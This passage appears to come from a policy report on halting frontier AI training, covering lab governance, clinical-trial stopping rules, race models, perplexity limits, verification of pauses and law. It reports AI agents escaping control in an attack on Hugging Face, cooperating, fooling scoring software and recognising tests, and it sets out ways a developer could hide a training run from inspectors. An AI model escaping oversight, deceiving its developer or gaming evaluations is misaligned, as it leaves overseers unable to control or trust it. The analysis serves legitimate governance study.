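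The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure safety would be prioritised.

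Delaware's attorney general published the terms in more detail. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

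Both company policy and an agreement with public officials give the committee the power to stop a release. Its authority over training is less certain. The terms let it oversee development, and a broad reading of "measures to reduce a risk" might include pausing a training run, but the terms only mention halting a release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, so there was no release to halt.

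The committee also depends on a board with divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site highly critical of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the company's board. The site calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the same people must protect the charitable mission and try to increase the company's value.

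The overlap has one advantage, which is that the Foundation's directors know what is happening inside the company. The rule about disregarding shareholders also helps in principle, but it is hard to enforce. A director who wants to release a model can usually find a reason tied to the mission, such as the good the model will do or the danger of leaving the field to a less careful rival.

On 16 November 2026, California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press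 that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers divide these roles differently and disclose less about them. The entries below come from policies published in 2025, some of which the companies have since revised.

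| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board; for releases, also its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | Internal teams, sometimes with outside comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and research teams | One or more company safety councils | Unclear |
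| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Unclear |
| xAI | Staff assigned to each risk | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Under version 2.2 of that policy, a decision to proceed needed approval from both the officer and the chief executive, which seems to have given the officer a veto. In 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder can disagree with the chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee can, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

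Under the same version, the two executives had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about certain decisions before acting on them. The Trust is a small group of people who have no financial interest in Anthropic and have the right to choose a majority of its directors. If the trustees thought a prototype was dangerous, they could warn the board or choose different directors, but they could not order a halt themselves. Choosing directors is also slow compared with a training run. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

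Google DeepMind's framework mentions three bodies that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. In 2025 the company said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council and that its chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. These senior people could probably stop a model if they agreed to. But they work for the company, and it has not published a rule that lets an independent director overrule them.

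Meta's framework refers to "senior-level decision-makers" without giving their titles. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so its directors would find it very difficult to force a halt he opposed. xAI's 2025 framework describes people responsible for particular risks and allows for shutting down a system in an emergency, but it does not describe an independent body that could order a shutdown against management's wishes.

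### When the people deciding want to continue

All these companies give the decision, at least initially, to executives who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Those executives know the model and can act quickly, but even if they sincerely care about safety, they may interpret ambiguous evidence in the model's favor when a launch depends on it.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how a release date can limit safety testing. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its main safety testing into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the testers finished. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some testers were getting only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4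 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. A week of testing would have missed those abilities, and the report to executives would have listed fewer problems.

A committee can also fail because nobody tells it what is happening. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had raised it.

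Hagey also describes a meeting at which Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. In both cases, the directors could ask questions, but they knew what to ask only because of a chance remark or a suspicious colleague. OpenAI's committee has the same weakness if it sees only the reports that management sends it, because its right to demand information helps only if its members know that something is missing.

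Money already spent can bias a decision too. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide research funds between parts of a company. They gave more money to a failing division when they had chosen to invest in it earlier themselves. An executive who approved an expensive training run is in a similar position when the first bad results arrive. Stopping won't bring the money back, so the executive should weigh the future benefits against the future risks.

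Outsiders can't easily show that a company continued a particular AI project because of what it had already spent, since finishing a nearly complete model often makes sense anyway. OpenAI was willing to lose its investment at least once, in September 2026, when it abandoned the run that had escaped instead of resuming it from a checkpoint. Companies can reduce the influence of past spending by having someone who did not approve the run decide whether to continue it.

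### Has a board ever overruled management?

Executives and other managers gave the known explanations for the seven stops described earlier, and none described a board or committee forcing a halt that management opposed. That is weak evidence that no board or committee has ever done so. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that OpenAI's committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever intervened, citing confidentiality. A committee may also stop a release without a vote if managers withdraw a model because they expect the committee to object.

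The nearest public case is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

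The directors had clear legal authority to remove Altman, but they could not make the decision last. Staff backed him for several reasons, including loyalty, the board's failure to explain itself, and a planned sale of employee shares that depended on the company's recovery. A board that halted a valuable model could face similar pressure, although it might do better if it published its evidence and had allies among the researchers. Halting one model is also a much smaller step than removing a chief executive.

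### What employees can do

Employees often know about a problem before any committee does, and their most direct power is to pause a run themselves. This works only if a mistaken pause doesn't damage the career of the person who made it. If a false alarm wastes a day of computing and failing to notice a model's escape could harm other companies, the developer should expect many more false alarms than it would like.

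Three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026. It asks developers to run drills, set up channels for receiving reports, and build ways to stop agents quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, which gives staff a category for reporting a failed escape attempt. Leadership still decides whether to start or resume a run, and should go ahead only when it is satisfied with the risk.

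Someone without the authority to stop a run can report the problem internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation of it, and the company promises to investigate and to correct any violations it confirms. Such a report could have helped in 2026, when one team saw evidence in May that agents were cooperating, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. But a channel run by the chief executive's own staff is poorly suited to a complaint about his decision, and an employee with such a complaint needs a way to reach independent directors.

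Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it. OpenAI now has outside assessors embedded in the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who has not been pre-approved. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

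California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter.

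The act has two important limits. Its special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something in a log might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. And its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee worried about a smaller attack might do better to report that the company had broken its published safety framework, which the act requires large developers to follow.

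None of this stops a run by itself. A monthly update is far too slow when an agent is already on the open internet. Retaliation can be hard to prove when a company gives another reason for firing someone. Legal protection is more useful against slower failures, such as a company repeatedly ignoring its own rules.

### What clinical trials do differently

Drug companies face a similar conflict. A company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug before the first signs of harm appear, and its staff badly want the drug to work. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians who see the results as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

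The committee agrees on its rules before it sees any results, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, one test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't real, but five tests spread evenly through the trial have about a 14% chance of doing so at least once. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, lowers the threshold to about 0.0005% for the first of five tests and about 4% for the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence that a drug does harm, because delay does more damage in that case.

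Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib shows how well this can work. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on it and was testing it in some 15,000 people. In December 2006, the monitoring committee found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap crossed the limit set for the trial in advance, so the committee recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the drug's development almost immediately, only days after its executives had promoted it to investors.

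Pfizer's committee could only make recommendations, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It was harder to ignore because its members did not work for Pfizer, it saw the data before Pfizer's managers did, and it followed a rule set before the result was known. A company that continued a trial against such advice would also have to explain itself to regulators and to the ethics boards responsible for the patients. Members of these committees are not fully independent, since the sponsor normally chooses and pays them, but their careers don't depend on the drug.

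An AI developer could copy most of this. It could appoint reviewers who own none of its shares and give them direct access to the logs, so they wouldn't depend on a summary from the team running the model. It could also give them safety tests that the training team never sees. This would partly replace the secrecy of a clinical trial, where the people treating patients usually don't know the interim results. Complete secrecy would be impossible, because engineers have to watch a training run to keep it working.

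The developer could also set a stopping rule. Suppose it accepts one minor rule violation in 10,000 tasks, reviews the run after every 10,000, and agrees to stop if a review finds four or more. If violations are independent and the true rate is one in 10,000, each review has about a 2% chance of stopping the run unnecessarily, which rises to about 17% over ten reviews. If the true rate is five times as high, the chance of stopping the run is about 73% at each review and 93% over two. Raising the limit to five would reduce unnecessary stops, but the developer would take longer to catch the worse model. A single escape to the live internet should stop the run.

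Other features of clinical trials are harder to apply to AI development. A trial has a comparison group, while an AI developer usually has only the previous model, which may have its own faults. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas patients do not try to hide their symptoms. Monitoring committees tend to meet every few months, but an RL run can go wrong within an hour, so a committee could not replace automatic stops and on-call staff. It would be better suited to deciding whether to restart a halted run, when there is time to examine the evidence and the managers who want to resume are least likely to be impartial.

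## Can one company afford to stop while its rivals continue?

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it did not know whether its competitors were working to similar standards. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and gave this as a reason for the whole industry to adopt common standards. A leading company can usually survive a stop of a few weeks, but a stop of several months is much harder to defend to staff and investors if rivals may use the time to overtake it.

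### What a stop costs

The most obvious cost is idle chips. If a developer pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips (both numbers are invented), leaving them all idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. The loss is usually smaller because the developer can use the chips for other work. OpenAI kept smaller runs and product work going in August, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic will continue smaller-scale research while it delays pretraining.

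A late model also earns less. If a model would have sold for a year before a better one replaced it, releasing it six weeks late without delaying the replacement cuts its sales by about 12%. Customers who move to a rival in the meantime may not come back.

A stop also takes up staff time. Business Today reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of people from its RL, pretraining and inference teams to safety work. Those teams will have fewer experienced people for as long as the transfers last, which could be much longer than six weeks.

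Companies seem to worry most about losing their position. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead over an American rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead.

Stopping can also benefit a company. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better recruits. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A developer that stops in time may also avoid an expensive accident. By the end of November, OpenAI had received a subpoena from Alabama and been sued by California over the Hugging Face attack.

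### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

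Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0, it doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

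s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can stay in front with a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the hostility between rivals. With a small lead over hostile rivals, it has to take large risks to stay in front.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

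| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best team and the second best tends to shrink. Surprisingly, the race also usually becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Without that knowledge, they take moderate precautions, but a leader that knows a rival is just behind has to drop most of its precautions.

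The model has only one race, with one winner and one choice for each team, while real developers release AI models every few months and can respond to one another. An accident in the model also hurts every team equally, but a real one can have consequences for a single developer, such as the subpoena that OpenAI received and its rivals did not.

### When the rival's choice matters

A smaller example shows why it can help to know what a rival is doing. Two companies each decide whether to pause or continue. The table gives one company's result, which combines lost business and the risk of disaster.

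| This company's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | −10 | −50 |
| Continue | 0 | −30 |
| Continue, if an accident would be mostly its own | −20 | −30 |

The first two rows show a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a company gets 0 by continuing and −10 by pausing. If the rival continues, the company gets −30 by continuing and −50 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, so knowing the rival's plans would not change the company's choice. Both companies therefore continue and get −30 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get −10 each.

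Now replace the second row with the third. A company that continues alone gets −20, because it would be responsible for most of the damage if something went wrong. Pausing is now better if the rival pauses, and continuing is still better if the rival continues. If r is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better bet when

−10r − 50(1 − r) > −20r − 30(1 − r),

which simplifies to r > 2/3. The company needs to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival. The clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies reflect a similar worry.

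The length of the pause also matters. If a shorter pause means the company loses 35 instead of 50 by pausing alone, it needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will pause too. If the loss is less than 30, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

This does not contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The teams in their model become more reckless when they learn how capable their rivals are, whereas these two companies need to learn whether the other has stopped. A company could reveal that it has stopped without revealing how capable it is.

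### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused in August and September without any agreement that others would do the same. PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and in September Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. If the first two rows of the table described the industry correctly, OpenAI's pauses would have been mistakes.

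The third row fits better. OpenAI had just had an accident of its own and had good reason to fear another. According to Zuckerberg, even Meta delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, so a company can oppose slowing down in general and still stop when its own model looks dangerous. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments that summer.

OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks. They show that a company can withstand a short stop while its rivals continue, but they provide little evidence about a six-month stop, during which the company could lose the lead.

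A company can protect itself by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic made such a pledge in June, on the condition that every rival joined, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would refuse. If five rivals decide independently and each has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 59%. Anthropic's November delay did not depend on its rivals, so it is a more useful example for them than the pledge.

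### Proposals for a common limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow down together. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use it for alignment work. A coordinated slowdown would give them that time without any of them losing its commercial advantage.

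The essay links to an open letter from AI company employees, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Support from employees matters because a company that slows down against its staff's wishes may lose them to a faster rival. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman wrote that pacing "will be well worth this cost" but does not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal.

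To agree on a limit, companies need something to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If a text has four tokens, a model might give the tokens that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that, 1/4, is their geometric average. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, so it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the tokens that appeared a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

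Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models. The middle column converts these scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
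| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from progress on this one measure, though nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects models in the last row to be harder to audit and more aware of when they are being tested. He also thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could make discoveries about pretraining too quickly for alignment and monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it.

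On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea as a company proposal. They want the first test to cover monitorability, or how reliably a developer can tell what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, and a developer that misses misbehaviour will also overrate its other evidence of safety. A rule might forbid anyone to train a model below 0.70 until their monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts, though OpenAI has not proposed specific numbers.

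In the two-company example, such a rule would make each company more confident that the other would pause. It would also reduce the loss from pausing first, since the rival would have to stop at the same point.

### Would the scores be comparable?

Pachocki concedes that companies use different test data. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which other companies don't have. Infocom, a Greek outlet relaying TechCrunch, notes that outsiders therefore cannot verify the scores, and that OpenAI's November proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce a limit.

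Models also divide text differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Both gave the whole word the same probability, but the second model seems twice as good. Mint's *Explained* therefore says that comparisons need the same data and the same way of dividing it. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would correct for differences in how models divide text, but not for differences in the data.

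A more serious weakness is that perplexity mostly measures pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity score. A developer could stop pretraining at the limit and still make its model more capable through RL, the stage in which OpenAI's model escaped in September.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. It is above zero because some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. Lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Negotiators choosing a limit would therefore not know how much improvement they were allowing.

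Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post in the thezvi newsletter, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to counting computing power, because much of AI's progress comes from using that power more efficiently. OpenAI also wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

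Pachocki accepts that publishing scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. This kind of information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. A limit could add to the danger when it ends, because the leader would reach it first and wait while others caught up, and they would all restart from nearly the same point. The next limit would have to be ready before they restarted.

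### Competition law and the advantage to large companies

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint slowdown by AI developers could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Exemptions such as the one for cooperative research give only partial protection.

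Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. A public promise to slow down reassures rivals, but it may also help a plaintiff argue that the companies had a deal.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to begin. They may have had different steps in mind, since a company can publish its scores or admit auditors on its own but needs other companies to agree to a common limit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse and offer their own plan for safety talks.

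Other critics also suspect self-interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a restriction Anthropic places on itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

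Few new companies could spend $200 million a year on evaluation, so the argument about cost is strong. It applies less to a limit on capability, which would stop the leaders first and let newcomers catch up. The rules could also exempt developers far below the limit from the expensive requirements. A company's support for rules that benefit it doesn't prove that it is acting out of self-interest, because a company that sincerely feared a careless rival would want the same rules.

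None of these proposals would hold back Chinese developers unless China joined them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute on races between two players. In one scenario, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei wants to prevent this by restricting China's access to advanced chips. According to the newspaper, the preprint finds that the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This suggests that sharing evidence about accidents could do more good than restricting chips.

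China and the United States would also need a way to check on each other. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. It says a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

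## Can outsiders verify or order a stop?

OpenAI's September pause ended three weeks before the company announced it, and in that time no government or auditor seems to have told the public that training had resumed.

To make halts dependable, outsiders must be able to learn that a prototype may be unsafe, confirm that an announced halt is real, and compel a halt if the company refuses. They can have one of these powers without the others. For example, an agency that can order a model off the market may have no way to find out about a dangerous model still in training, and an evaluator who works alongside a company's engineers may see everything but have no authority to order a halt.

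Outsiders learn about unsafe prototypes mostly from the developers, through the reports that the law requires and whatever else the developers choose to publish. Sometimes a victim notices first, as Hugging Face did. No public body routinely confirms that training has stopped. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic come closest. The US Commerce Department can restrict foreigners' access to a model, the European Commission can restrict its sale in the EU, and a court can order a company to stop breaking the law. But no outside authority is publicly known to have halted a training run.

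### What would prove that training has stopped

The most direct evidence is a record of what the developer's chips were doing. A developer with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for over two weeks. If its records cover only 95% of them, the missing 5% could hide a sizeable reinforcement learning run using 5,000 chips for the whole two weeks. The records therefore have to be nearly complete. An inspector also needs to compare them with data the developer doesn't produce, such as electricity readings or a cloud provider's bills.

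Software can make later edits to the records easy to detect. It gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If the company gives an outsider the latest hash every day, changing an old entry will produce hashes that no longer match the outsider's copies. This method can't detect work that the software never recorded.

An inspector can also use fingerprints to check that a checkpoint hasn't changed during a halt. The developer gives the inspector the fingerprint of the model's latest checkpoint on the day of the halt, and the inspector later compares it with the fingerprint of the file from which training resumes. The developer could still have trained a second copy in the meantime and put it aside.

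Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes finding such copies by checking the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was holding. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to produce training records that explained the fingerprints. The fingerprints can distinguish training from answering questions because only training changes a model's weights. A data centre that was only serving customers would show the same few fingerprints week after week.

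If a secret run uses 5% of the chips, inspectors who choose 60 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If it uses 0.5%, they need about 600 chips for the same chance. No number of checks at known sites will find a run in a data centre the inspectors don't know about.

Moving the work elsewhere is therefore the hardest evasion to rule out. A developer could rent chips under another company's name or use a partner's data centre abroad. It could also label training as evaluation or ordinary staff use, because much of the computing in an RL run goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks very similar until someone updates the weights. A developer could leave the main weights alone and train a small add-on file, so the fingerprints would have to cover everything loaded on the chip. A halt to large runs also doesn't prevent researchers from working out a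 better training method on a few hundred chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and programmes for interviewing staff or protecting whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined attacker. The study also covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips, not small projects.

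Baker and colleagues were thinking of governments that distrust one another. A national regulator checking a company at home has an easier job because it can question employees under oath and punish false records. To confirm a two-week pause, it would need a list of the company's computing sites, the scheduling records for each, and permission to talk to the engineers, but probably not new chips. Confirming that a company has deleted a model is much harder with any of these methods, because inspectors can't check copies they don't know about.

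### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with evaluators who had inside access, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI has also brought in Apollo Research and others.

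It is less clear how much these evaluators can see. Amodei's standard is the same kind of access an employee has. An employee can ask a colleague directly whether a run is still going, but Apollo can't freely choose whom to interview. An evaluator who suspects a hidden run may not want to tell the company whom they plan to ask.

The outside reviews published in 2026 were useful, but they examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved and whether its monitors worked, and did not set out to establish whether a pause had taken full effect. So although outsiders know more about prototypes because of the pledges, they still have little power to confirm halts. The companies could easily fix part of this by asking evaluators to publish what each halt covered and the dates it began and ended.

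Evaluators depend on developers for access and often for money. Even if a developer cannot make payment depend on a good result, it can decline to renew the contract. A public body could reduce this financial pressure by choosing the evaluators and charging developers for the evaluations.

### What the law reaches before release

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate what companies publish or sell, and they reach prototypes unevenly.

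Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, so the Commission can learn about a very large model before it is finished. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run and expect developers to manage its risks from then on. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that nobody intends to sell in Europe, such as the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

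Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to keep a prototype from European customers, but they don't clearly allow it to stop a training run outside the EU.

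The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers more of a model's development. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This rule can require them to stop work on a prototype, but each signatory decides what is acceptable. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but only implies that it would also stop developing it. It also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A regulator with this record could ask why work continued after one of those conditions occurred.

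California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, explicitly covers internal deployment. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident are reportable only if someone has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to escape control can also be reportable, but only if it does so in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and its agents were mostly trying to fool scoring software, so the act may not have required a report.

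SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act could help outsiders confirm a halt, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that announced a safety pause and secretly kept training might be breaking the law. The act also protects some whistleblowers, who are most likely to reveal such a deception.

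New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

In 2024, California considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, including its training, before they began to train it. The attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. After the failed automatic stop of September 2026, the shutdown requirement looks more reasonable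 than its critics allowed, though it would not have guaranteed that a shutdown worked.

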